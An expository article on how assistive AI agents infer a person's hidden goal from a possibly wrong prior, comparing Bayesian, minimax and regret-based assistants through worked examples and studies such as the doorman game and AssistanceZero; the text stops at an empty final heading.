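# Assisting people when the prior over their goals may be badly wrong

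## Helping someone whose goal is hidden

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an assistance problem is one in which a helper works for a person whose goal the helper cannot see. For example, a file manager might suggest a folder before the user has shown where the document belongs, or a porter might pick up a suitcase before the guest has named a floor. The assistant has to guess the goal from what it observes, and waiting for certainty would usually mean giving no help at all. It therefore starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each goal the person might have. A good prior lets the assistant give suitable help early, while a bad one leads it to keep offering things nobody wants. The question is how much harm a bad prior does, and how far an assistant can limit that harm while still using what it does know.

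A prior over goals can come from several sources, none of them fully reliable. The most natural is a record of the same person's earlier goals. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe estimating the prior by counting how often each goal came up, with a small correction to avoid extreme values. But counts build up slowly, and a new user has none. The paper itself uses an uninformative prior and leaves borrowing one from a population of other people to future work. A prior can also be learned from existing data. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They drew the training goals from a collection of houses, so the assistant's expectations about a new builder come from what earlier builders made.

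The problem is worse for assistants that work in ordinary language, where a goal can be anything a person can put into words. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) concede in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that there may be no trustworthy model of the prior over users' intentions. Their system has a language model propose a handful of candidate intentions and score how well each fits the conversation so far. Theoretical work has mostly avoided the problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the usual practice of assuming that the person and the assistant both know the distribution of goals, which makes the prior correct by definition.

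### The hidden-goal process

Fern and colleagues modeled the problem as a hidden-goal Markov decision process (HGMDP). A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of acting step by step in a world whose next state depends only on the current state and the action. An HGMDP is an MDP in which the person's goal is hidden from the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues count this model among the origins of what are now called "assistance games", in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person fully knows. The "doorman" game, which Fern and colleagues used for an experiment, illustrates the parts of an HGMDP. A person crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch something such as wood, food or gold, and has to get through a door at every step. The assistant can open doors.

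- The states, *S*. In the game a state is the person's square together with the door that stands open, if any, which makes 245 states.
- The goals, *G*, a finite set. Here there is one for each thing to fetch. The goal does not change within an episode.
- The actions, *A* for the person and *A′* for the assistant. The person opens doors, moves and picks things up. The assistant opens one of four doors or does nothing.
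- The transition function, *T*, which gives the probability of each next state after an action.
- The reward function, *R*, which counts everything from the person's side. In the game, having to open a door oneself costs 1.
- The person's policy, π, which gives the probability of each action the person might take in a given state with a given goal. It need not be a good policy.
- Two starting distributions, *I_S* over states and *I_G* over goals.

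Each episode begins with a draw of a state and a goal. The person and the assistant then alternate actions until one of those actions reaches the goal or time runs out. The assistant sees the state and every action the person takes, but never the goal. It may base its choice on the whole history, not just the current state, because an action the person took five moves ago can still be evidence of their goal.

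The distribution *I_G* has two roles in this definition that need to be separated. One is the true goal distribution, *p*, which is how often people really have each goal. The other is the goal prior, *q*, which the assistant holds before it sees the person act and uses in its calculations. When *p* and *q* are the same, the assistant still faces a hard planning problem, but it can trust its prior.

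Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the effect of every action is certain. This places it among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. However, the proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Everyday actions, such as walking to the kitchen or opening a folder, usually reveal more, which is a reason to look at a narrower model.

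### The helper-action model

In the narrower model, the helper-action MDP (HAMDP), the assistant has one helper action for each move the person can make. For example, opening the left-hand door is the helper action for going left. Before each of the person's moves, the assistant picks one helper action, in effect offering the matching move. In each state, the person finds a certain set of moves acceptable because they are about equally good for reaching the goal. If the offered move is in that set, the person makes it and the pair earns one point, which is the only reward in the model. Otherwise, the person makes some acceptable move instead and the score doesn't change.

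Fern and colleagues showed that perfect planning is still PSPACE-complete in the worst case, even with this simplification. But the simplification lets researchers prove how well simple strategies perform, under three assumptions about the person and the help.

The person must be able to pursue the goal competently without help. Sensible moves towards it give the assistant some evidence of the goal at nearly every step, but random wandering gives none. Modest lapses seem tolerable. In the doorman experiment, the assistant helped 12 graduate students and still cut the effort needed by about half when they took roundabout routes.

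The assumption that a person will always take up useful help is less secure than it looks. Some of the students kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, so they did not use a door it opened on an equally short path. An assistant that treats every refusal as proof that its offer did not serve the person's goal would be wrong in such cases.

Useless help must never hurt. In the doorman game, opening the wrong door is exactly as bad as standing still, so the assistant has no reason ever to stand still. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) finds the same pattern in software where the user has the final word, from autocomplete to Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip", the animated office helper. Ignoring the Paperclip perhaps took no keystrokes, but it did take attention, and the 2014 paper claims only that a wrong shortcut or door adds no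 *physical* cost. The assumption fails in other settings. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, a wrongly placed block loses a point, and in a kitchen game run by Fern and colleagues, the person could not ignore what the assistant did.

Fern and colleagues say that practical systems do not easily meet these conditions. The model also leaves out conversation. The assistant cannot ask questions, and the person acts as if unaware that anyone is trying to infer their goal from their moves, so they never choose a move merely to signal what they want. These simplifications isolate the effect of a bad prior, and a wrong guess loses only the help that a right guess would have given.

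### Regret and bits

Assistants are usually judged against an oracle assistant, an imaginary helper that knows the person's goal. In the helper-action model, the oracle earns a point at every step because it can always offer an acceptable move. Outside that model, even an oracle cannot always help. In the doorman experiment, it would have saved only 78% of the person's actions, because the person always opened the first door. The two real assistants saved 55% and 51%, and one that opened doors at random would have saved 25%.

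Regret is the oracle's reward minus the assistant's. In the helper-action model, the assistant loses one point each time the person does not take up a helper action it offers, so regret is the number of refused offers. If the person takes up seven offers and refuses three, the assistant earns 7 where the oracle earns 10, and its regret is 3.

That count depends on the goal, and it can be summarized by its average across goals or by its maximum. Suppose an assistant gets no refusals when the goal is A, one when it is B and four when it is C, and that people have these goals with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its expected regret is (0.7 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) = 0.6, and its worst-case regret is 4.

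"Regret" is also defined in other ways. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, and measures their regret against a fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. The assistant in that best pair still learns about the goal only through the person's action. If there are three possible goals and the person has only two actions to show them, that assistant will sometimes do worse than an oracle that knows the goal. A pair can therefore have small regret on this measure but large regret against the oracle.

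Each action the person takes can rule out some goals, and the goals not yet ruled out are called consistent. Suppose the goal is one of four folders, A, B, C and D, with prior probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the assistant offers a shortcut that would serve A or B. If the person refuses it, only C and D are consistent. Dividing their prior probabilities by their total, 0.3, gives two thirds for C and one third for D.

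The two remaining measures come from information theory. They bear on assistance because each response to an offer is itself a small piece of information about the goal. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. For a distribution *p* over goals *g* it is the average of log 1/*p*(*g*):

H(*p*) = Σ *p*(*g*) log 1/*p*(*g*)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Four equally likely folders have an entropy of 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. This is also the average length of the best binary code for naming the folder, which uses names of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits.

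Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the price of using the wrong distribution. *Relative Entropy and Mutual Information*, a set of notes on information theory, describes it as the inefficiency of assuming *q* when the truth is *p*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*g*) log (*p*(*g*)/*q*(*g*))

If someone builds the code for the same four folders with the probabilities in the wrong order, 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the names have 3, 3, 2 and 1 digits. The average length rises from 1.75 to 2.625 bits, and the difference, 0.875 bits, is the relative entropy.

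Relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions. If two goals are actually equally likely and the prior gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the relative entropy is about 0.74 bits. If the goals have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the prior treats them as equally likely, it is about 0.53 bits. In this example, unfounded confidence produces a larger relative entropy than unfounded doubt. As the prior for a goal that people do have shrinks towards zero, the relative entropy grows without limit, and at zero it is infinite.

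### A corridor with sixteen rooms

A simplified version of the doorman game lets us compare assistants by hand. A corridor has 16 rooms. The person starts in front of room 1 and is going to a room that only they know. At each of the first 15 rooms they either enter or walk on, and if they walk past room 15 they end up in room 16. Before each decision, the assistant opens either the door to that room or the door that leads further along the corridor. If the person needs that door, the pair earns a point. If not, the person opens the other door and is no worse off than without an assistant.

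All three assumptions of the helper-action model hold here, and exactly one move is acceptable at each step. A person bound for room 5 makes five decisions, walking on four times and then entering, so an oracle would earn 5. If the assistant begins by opening the door of room 1 and the person walks on, the assistant has had one offer refused, its regret is 1, and 15 goals remain consistent with the person's behavior.

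The assistant's prior over goals comes from the rule that the person enters each room they reach with probability 0.9. Perhaps someone kept a log on another floor, where nine in ten visitors entered the first room they came to. Room 1 then has probability 0.9, room 2 has 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, room 3 has 0.009, and so on down to room 16, which has probability 10⁻¹⁵ because the person reaches it only by passing the other fifteen. The entropy of this prior is about 0.52 bits, compared with 4 bits for a uniform prior over the 16 rooms.

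The rule does not look reckless when applied to one room at a time, since sensible people are often 90% sure of things. The probability at the far end is tiny because fifteen such judgements are multiplied as if they were independent. A human porter who had watched a visitor walk past six doors would begin to suspect that the log from the other floor did not apply to this visitor. The prior does not allow for that possibility, so it still assigns a probability of 0.9 to the visitor entering the seventh room.

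Three kinds of assistant could help in this corridor. The Bayesian assistant trusts the goal prior, and at each step makes the offer that serves the largest share of prior probability among the goals not yet ruled out. The minimax assistant ignores the probabilities and chooses its offers to minimize the number of refusals in the worst case over all goals. A third assistant aims to keep its regret within a known bound whatever the goal. It borrows from universal coding, which compresses data nearly as well as the best code in a class even when that code isn't known in advance, and from prediction with expert advice, which weights many predictors by their past mistakes.

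## The Bayesian assistant, which trusts its prior

A Bayesian assistant starts with a prior over the person's goals, updates it using Bayes' rule each time the person acts, and gives whatever help has the highest expected reward. To update, it multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance that someone with that goal would have taken that action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user is equally likely to be looking for folder A or folder B, and opens a menu that 80% of people looking for A would open but only 20% of people looking for B would. The probabilities become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

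If the goal prior matches the true goal distribution and the assistant understands how people behave, no other strategy gives more help over a long run of people than trusting the prior. Expected reward is an average over goals, weighted by how common they are. Another assistant may do better for some goals, but after weighting it will lose at least as much on the others. Caution also means giving less help. For example, if nine in ten visitors go to room 1, a porter who ignores this will leave most of them to open their own door.

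Finding the best Bayesian strategy can be intractable even in the helper-action model, but a much simpler rule guarantees a limit on the number of refused offers, both for each goal separately and on average.

### The coarsened-posterior rule

Under the rule that Fern and colleagues analyze, the assistant looks only one step ahead. It keeps a list of the consistent goals. For each move it could offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the goals on the list for which that move is acceptable, and it offers the move with the largest total. If *q* is the prior, *C* is the set of consistent goals, and *G*(*s*, *a*) is the set of goals for which move *a* is acceptable in state *s*, the assistant offers the *a* that maximizes *q*(*C* ∩ *G*(*s*, *a*)).

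This rule is called a "coarsened posterior" because it uses less information than Bayes' rule. It either rules a goal out or leaves its weight unchanged. Suppose someone heading for A would always make a particular move, and someone heading for B would make it half the time. After seeing the move, a full Bayesian would double the odds of A relative to B, but the coarsened rule would leave them unchanged.

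Even so, every refusal removes at least half of the total prior probability of the remaining consistent goals. Call that total *M*, and suppose the assistant offers move *a* but the person makes move *b*.

1. If the goals that *a* serves hold at least half of *M*, the refusal rules all of them out, because a person with any of those goals would have taken the offer. At most half of *M* remains.
2. If the goals that *a* serves hold less than half of *M*, so do the goals that *b* serves, because the assistant offered the move with the largest total. The person made move *b*, so only goals that *b* serves can remain. Again, less than half of *M* is left.
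3. *M* starts at 1, and an accepted offer can never increase it. After *n* refusals it is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ.
4. The person's actual goal *g* always stays consistent, so *q*(*g*) is no larger than *M*. This means that *q*(*g*) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, or *n* ≤ log 1/*q*(*g*).

The second step matters when there are more than two ways to go. At a junction, the left, middle and right passages might lead to goals with total probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The assistant offers the left passage, although the person will probably refuse it. If they take the middle one, the goals that remain have a total prior probability of 0.35, which is still less than half.

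The limit grows slowly as goals become less likely. The rule leads to at most 3 refusals for a goal with a prior probability of one in ten, 6 for one in a hundred and 19 for one in a million, however long the task lasts. If people's goals follow the prior, the average of log 1/*p*(*g*) is the entropy, so the expected number of refusals is at most H(*p*). The limit for each goal still holds when the prior is wrong, but its average is then higher than the entropy of the true distribution of goals.

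### How close the rule comes to the best possible

In some tasks, no assistant can avoid refusals. In an example from Fern and colleagues, the person walks through a tree of forks, turning left or right at each one, and each endpoint is an equally likely goal. Earlier turns don't help predict the next one, so every offer has an even chance of being refused. Reaching one of |*G*| goals takes log |*G*| turns, so any assistant averages log |*G*|/2 refusals. With 16 goals, the simple rule guarantees an average of no more than 4 refusals, and no assistant can average fewer than 2. Fern and colleagues left the gap between these bounds as an open problem.

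They did prove that the rule is optimal, given a correct prior, when each goal leaves the person only one acceptable move in each state. The person then makes the same move whatever the assistant offers. Since the offer affects neither where the person goes next nor what the assistant learns, the assistant gains nothing by making a less promising offer to get information. Coarsening loses nothing either, because each goal either guarantees a given move or rules it out.

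The gap also closes in this case, at least if the surroundings respond predictably. When the most likely next move has probability *m*, the person refuses the assistant's offer with probability 1 − *m*, and the entropy of the person's next move is at least 2(1 − *m*) bits. The goal determines all the person's moves, so the entropies of successive moves cannot add up to more than the entropy of the goal. The expected number of refusals is therefore at most half the entropy of the goal, and it equals half in the tree of forks.

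When a person has two acceptable moves, an offer can change which one they make and therefore what the assistant learns. This happens in the doorman game, which often has two equally short routes, so the optimality proof doesn't cover that game.

### The rule in the corridor

The corridor with sixteen rooms meets the condition for optimality. At every step, the person is nine times as likely under the prior to enter the next room as to walk on, so the assistant always opens that room's door. A person going to room 5 refuses the first four offers and accepts the fifth.

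If the prior is right, the first offer fails for one visitor in 10, the second for one in 100, and so on. The average number of refusals is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.11. This average is well within the entropy bound of 0.52, because each refusal rules out nine-tenths of the remaining probability instead of the guaranteed half. The assistant earns about 1 point per visitor, while an oracle would earn 1.11.

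For a person going to room 16, all 15 offers fail and the assistant gives no help. The general limit is too loose to help here, since it allows as many as 49 refusals in a longer task for a goal with prior probability 10⁻¹⁵. If the prior is right, such a visitor is so rare that the failure hardly matters. But if the log came from a floor where people behave differently, the failure could happen every day.

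### Two studies with people

The assistants in the doorman experiment used the full posterior instead of the coarsened one, as did those in a similar experiment that Fern and colleagues ran with 12 students in a kitchen game. For each possible goal, the assistants estimated how much effort the task would still take after they took a given action, then averaged the estimates, weighting each by the current probability of that goal. This method assumes the goal will become known right after the next action, so it gives no weight to what the assistant might learn from that action.

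In the doorman game, the person started from the center square, and the assistant updated its model of the person's behavior after each trial. In the kitchen game, the person prepared one of eight dishes using ingredients from two shelves. The person could take the ingredients out in any order but had to mix them before heating them. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat, taking several actions in a row if needed. The researchers did not let it pour, because no one could undo that.

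They compared two ways of estimating the remaining effort. One simulated the person finishing alone, and the other assumed the assistant would keep helping as well as possible.

| Game | Estimate of remaining effort | Actions without help | Actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | Person finishes alone | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman | Assistant keeps helping | 882 | 435 | 51% |
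| Kitchen | Person finishes alone | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen | Assistant keeps helping | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The figures for actions without help assume a perfectly efficient person, so they probably understate the savings. In the doorman game, the assistants improved on opening doors at random by roughly half as much as an oracle would have. In the kitchen, the more successful assistant was also bolder, while the other tended to wait until one recipe was far more likely than the rest.

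Looking further ahead helped only a little. In simulations based on the students' recorded behavior, a three-step search raised the doorman saving from 54% to 62%, but it took 2.6 seconds per action instead of 0.03. In the kitchen it made no clear difference. This supports the view that simple, short-sighted help is often good enough when people's actions reveal their goals quickly.

The studies are weaker evidence about goal priors. The assistants used an uninformative prior, and in the doorman game the software picked each goal at random, so a flat prior was about right. The savings came from interpreting what people did, without knowing what they usually wanted. None of the studies tested an assistant that started with a confident but wrong prior.

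### Assistance games

In the hidden-goal model, the person never adapts to the assistant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person as a second player. The two see each other's actions and share a reward. Because the person gains whenever the assistant understands them better, they have a reason to teach it.

In one example, a person and an assistant make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and each staple at 1 − θ. They first make two items in any combination, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone working alone would make two paperclips whenever θ was above 0.5. But if a person whose θ is 0.52 did this, an assistant with a uniform prior would infer that θ was about 0.75 on average and make 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8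 to this person, while 50 of each would be worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, which loses 0.04 on their own work but shows the assistant that they want both.

This works only if the two players agree about the prior, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that both know the distribution from which chance draws the goal. Suppose instead that the person thinks the assistant has a uniform prior, but the assistant is almost sure that people value the two items about equally. A person who wants only paperclips makes two of them and expects the assistant to make 90 more. The assistant infers only a slight preference and makes 50 of each item, so the person gets 50 more paperclips instead of 90.

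Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the players can act optimally using only the current state and the assistant's current probabilities for the goals. This is another argument for the Bayesian approach, since an assistant that keeps its probabilities up to date needs no other record of the past. But it also means an error in the starting probabilities can affect everything the assistant does afterwards.

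### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the approach up to building Minecraft houses on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. An assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning, where it learns from the rewards its actions bring, built only 7% of the house even after careful tuning. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

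AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network takes the history so far and predicts four things: which assistant actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which type of block belongs at each location, and what the person will do next. A tree search, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to evaluate possible sequences of actions. Because each block is scored separately, the network needs only the probabilities of block types at each location and doesn't have to list every possible house.

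With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block actions from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more lifelike simulation to compare it with an assistant trained much like a language model, first to predict a builder's actions and then to imitate an expert helper. That assistant reduced the person's actions only from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179.

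Sixteen people then built houses alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

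AssistanceZero's prior is what it learned from its training houses, not a separate list of probabilities. The houses came from an earlier study whose participants built whatever they liked. The researchers shrank some of them to fit the grid and kept others aside for testing. The test houses were therefore new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. The experiment shows that a learned prior can work for new goals of a familiar kind, but not what would happen if someone wanted to build a bridge or a maze.

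Even within the collection, the assistant's goal predictions tended to favor the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built about 18% of the house instead of about 25%, although the margins of error overlap.

### The shared prior in 2026

Work from 2026 is divided on whether to assume a shared, correct prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* keeps the assumption but shows how a confident prior can leave a person unable to correct an assistant. In its example, a person and an assistant are building one of two shapes from four blocks. They have stacked two, and each will add one more, the person first. The squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point.

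A "literal" assistant assumes that the person acts as if they were building alone. Someone who wants the squat shape will put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could place either block first, so they will choose the side half the time. If the assistant's prior for the squat shape is *b*, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). A prior of 0.2, for example, rises only to one third, so the assistant finishes the tall shape. It also finishes the tall shape if the person puts their block on top. So whenever *b* is below one third, a person who wants the squat shape cannot get it.

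A "pragmatic" assistant expects the person to choose moves partly for what they communicate. A person who wanted the tall shape would put their block on top, because even a literal assistant would understand that. The assistant therefore infers that a block at the side means the squat shape. If the person reliably reasons this way, a single move makes the assistant certain of the goal under any prior that gives both shapes a nonzero probability. The paper proves that this reasoning is optimal whenever each goal has its own signal and sending it has no downside for the person.

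The pragmatic assistant depends less on its goal prior but more on its assumptions about the person. Suppose that nine in ten people want the tall shape, that the prior is correct, and that people act as if they were building alone. The literal assistant always finishes the tall shape, so it is right 90% of the time. The pragmatic assistant misunderstands half of those who want the tall shape, so it is right only 55% of the time. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves a related result for all games with a shared reward: a literal assistant paired with a person who teaches does better than an assistant that expects teaching paired with a person who doesn't teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that pragmatic assistants respond more to what people do, which gives people more control even when the assistant's model of them is inaccurate.

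That control is useful only if the assistant reads the signals as the person meant them. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who is still learning which of several options is best and can use their choices as a code to tell the assistant what they have found. The person and the assistant can learn as efficiently as possible if they share the code, but can do arbitrarily badly if they don't.

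Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use no prior over goals. In their model, the person's preferences can follow any sequence that doesn't depend on what happens in the game. After each round, the assistant learns only the reward for what it did. They prove a guarantee relative to a target of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best fixed pair's reward. Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall from this target grows at most roughly as *T*^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false.

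This removes the need for a correct prior, but it is demanding for the person, who has to work out what a single planner would choose for both players and then carry out their own part of the plan. The guarantee also becomes meaningful only after many rounds, so it is of little use to an assistant meeting someone for the first time.

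## The minimax assistant, which prepares for the worst case

The minimax assistant chooses the strategy whose worst result across all the listed goals is the least bad. It does not use a prior, so it can offer a worst-case guarantee the first time it meets someone, even without a trustworthy prior. "Worst" can mean either the lowest payoff or the largest regret, and these often favor different strategies.

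### Lowest payoff and largest regret

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging a strategy by its lowest payoff, a rule called maximin. In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed an alternative called minimax regret. For each goal, it measures how much less a strategy earns than the best available strategy for that goal. It then picks the strategy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Suppose someone opens a program to find either this week's report or an old contract. The assistant can show a list of recent files or a search box, and its payoff is the number of seconds it saves the person.

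| The assistant shows | Person wants the report | Person wants the contract | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent files | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Search box | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Maximin favors the search box, which always saves at least one second. Minimax regret favors the recent files, because they save someone who wants the contract only one second less than the best option would, while the search box would save someone who wants the report eight seconds less.

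Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the weakness of comparing options only by their payoffs. If every option does badly in one scenario, that scenario can determine the choice, even when the options hardly differ in it. An assistant's list of possible goals will often include a few that the assistant can do little to advance, and under maximin those goals would determine how it treats people with other goals.

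### Tree rank

For one class of helper-action tasks, Fern and colleagues found the minimax regret exactly. Each goal must leave the person only one acceptable move in each state, and the surroundings must respond predictably. One can then draw every path the person might take as a tree. Each node is a state together with the goals that are still consistent there, and each branch is a move that at least one of those goals requires. The rank of a node follows from the ranks of the nodes its branches lead to:

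- A node where the task is over has rank 0.
- If two or more branches tie for the highest rank, the node's rank is one higher than theirs.
- Otherwise, the node has the same rank as its highest branch.

The rank of the starting node is the smallest number of refused offers that an assistant can guarantee, provided it does not choose its offers at random. The proof works backward from the ends of the tree. Suppose the claim holds for every branch from a node, and the highest rank among those branches is *r*.

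1. If only one branch has rank *r*, the assistant offers that one. If the person accepts, at most *r* refusals follow. If they refuse, they go to a branch of rank *r* − 1 or less, so the total is still at most *r*. No other offer can guarantee less, because the person may need the branch of rank *r* anyway.
2. If two branches have rank *r*, the person may need whichever one the assistant did not offer. That costs one refusal now and up to *r* later, or *r* + 1 in all.

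In the corridor with sixteen rooms, both choices at room 15 end the task, so that node has rank 1. At every earlier room, entering leads to rank 0 and walking on leads to rank 1, so the rank stays at 1 back to the start. The minimax assistant keeps opening the corridor door. A visitor refuses once, at the right room, or never if they are bound for room 16. A corridor with a thousand rooms would also have rank 1.

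A balanced tree of forks is much worse. Every fork has two branches of equal rank, so the rank rises by one at each level and reaches log |*G*|, which is 4 for 16 goals.

The shape of the tree can therefore matter more than the number of goals. Suppose a left-hand passage leads to a corridor of 12 rooms and a right-hand passage leads to four rooms at the ends of a balanced tree. The left-hand passage has rank 1 and the right-hand passage has rank 2, so the minimax assistant offers the right-hand passage first, although it leads to only a quarter of the goals. The person then refuses at most two offers. An assistant that counted goals would offer the left-hand passage first, and the person could refuse three offers.

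Maximin gives no guidance in the sixteen-room corridor, because every strategy that doesn't involve chance leaves some visitor without help and so has a worst-case score of zero. To earn a point from everyone, the assistant would have to open each room's door in turn, but it would then earn nothing from a visitor to room 16.

Fern and colleagues conclude that finding the minimax strategy takes only polynomial time in this class of tasks. The tree has at most one path per goal, and a single pass through it gives both the rank and the best offer at each node.

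This changes when a goal can leave the person several acceptable moves, as in the doorman game, because the person's route then depends on the offers. Fern and colleagues proved that minimizing the worst-case regret over a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, even with a fixed limit on the number of acceptable moves. A computer can check a proposed strategy quickly, but nobody knows a quick method that always finds the best one.

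Checking a strategy is quick because a path for a given goal splits only when the person refuses an offer. Some strategy always keeps refusals to log |*G*| or fewer, so a goal with at most *k* acceptable moves at each step needs at most *k*^(log |*G*|) endings. With 16 goals and two acceptable moves, that makes 16 endings per goal and 256 in total. The proof that finding a strategy is hard turns a standard logic puzzle into an assistance task. Each goal is a condition on a set of true-or-false variables, and the assistant's offers set the variables. The person refuses only the last offer, and only if their condition is false, so a strategy that avoids refusals for every goal solves the puzzle.

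### The least favorable prior

Choosing offers at random can improve the guarantee. If an assistant tosses a coin at every fork in the balanced tree, it is refused twice on average, whichever of the 16 goals the person has, whereas any predictable assistant is refused four times for some goal. A minimax assistant that randomizes minimizes the largest *expected* regret over the goals.

This version of the problem is a game. The assistant chooses a strategy and an imaginary opponent chooses the person's goal, and either may choose at random. An opponent who picks goals at random is in effect choosing a prior. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that, with finitely many strategies and goals, it makes no difference who commits first:

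min over strategies σ of max over goals *g* of *R*(σ, *g*) = max over priors *q* of min over σ of Σ *q*(*g*) *R*(σ, *g*)

Here *R*(σ, *g*) is the expected regret of strategy σ when the goal is *g*. The prior that achieves the maximum on the right is called least favorable, because even the assistant best suited to it has high regret. A minimax strategy does as well against this prior as any strategy can, so it is also a Bayesian strategy for an assistant that holds this prior.

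In the file example, the least favorable prior gives the report a probability of 1/9. Under that prior, recent files and the search box each save 10/9 of a second on average. The minimax assistant shows recent files eight times out of nine and the search box otherwise, so its expected regret is 8/9 of a second for both goals.

For the balanced tree, the least favorable prior is uniform. For the corridor, it gives the visitor an even chance of entering each room they reach, so room 1 has probability 1/2, room 2 has 1/4, and so on. Under that prior, every assistant averages about 0.99997 refusals, so randomizing hardly improves on the guarantee of one refusal.

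The Bayesian and minimax assistants thus disagree about which prior to use. In the corridor, the Bayesian assistant believes, based on a log, that visitors enter nine rooms in ten, while the minimax assistant acts as if they entered one in two. The second figure comes entirely from the corridor's layout rather than from a forecast, so it would be the same even if nobody had ever used rooms 2 to 16.

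An assistant that believes the least favorable prior can still miss the minimax guarantee. Under the even-chance prior, all offers in the corridor are equally good, so a Bayesian assistant could reasonably open every room's door, and a visitor to room 16 would then refuse 15 offers. Among the strategies that are optimal under this prior, the minimax strategy is the one that also meets the guarantee for each goal.

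The minimax choice may also not be optimal under any prior if the assistant isn't allowed to randomize. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three scenarios in which option *x* has losses of 4, 3 and 3, *y* has losses of 0, 5 and 2, and *z* has losses of 5, 0 and 0. The minimax choice is *x*, but no set of probabilities over the scenarios gives *x* the lowest expected loss. Tossing a fair coin to choose between *y* and *z* gives expected losses of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than those of *x* in every scenario.

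### Deciding which questions to ask

A goal may also be a matter of degree, such as how much someone values speed over cost. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes a system that acts for a user whose utility function is known only to lie in some feasible set. Minimax regret applies here too, with an adversary choosing the utility function from that set.

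Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used this idea to decide what to ask a person. Their system starts with an upper and a lower limit for the reward of each action in each state. It finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, δ, which means that no other policy can beat it by more than δ for any rewards within those limits. If δ is too large, the system asks whether a particular reward is at least the value halfway between its limits, and the answer halves the range for that reward.

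Their best method favors questions about rewards that are both uncertain and relevant. It multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's best alternative, would collect that reward. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. By then it had removed only about a third of the total uncertainty about the rewards. Always asking about the widest range removed 84% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly.

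In a simulated task of sharing computing resources between two servers, the method reduced regret almost to zero with 200 questions and asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards. A comparable method based on maximin asked about 68% of them. On the random problems, the regret-based method soon beat maximin even at raising the lowest payoff, because its questions were more informative.

In these tests, a simulated user answered every question correctly. Real people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, and a single wrong answer could permanently exclude the true reward. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. Exact calculation was also practical only for small problems, although a faster approximation was off by well under 10% on average.

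### Assistants for unfamiliar people

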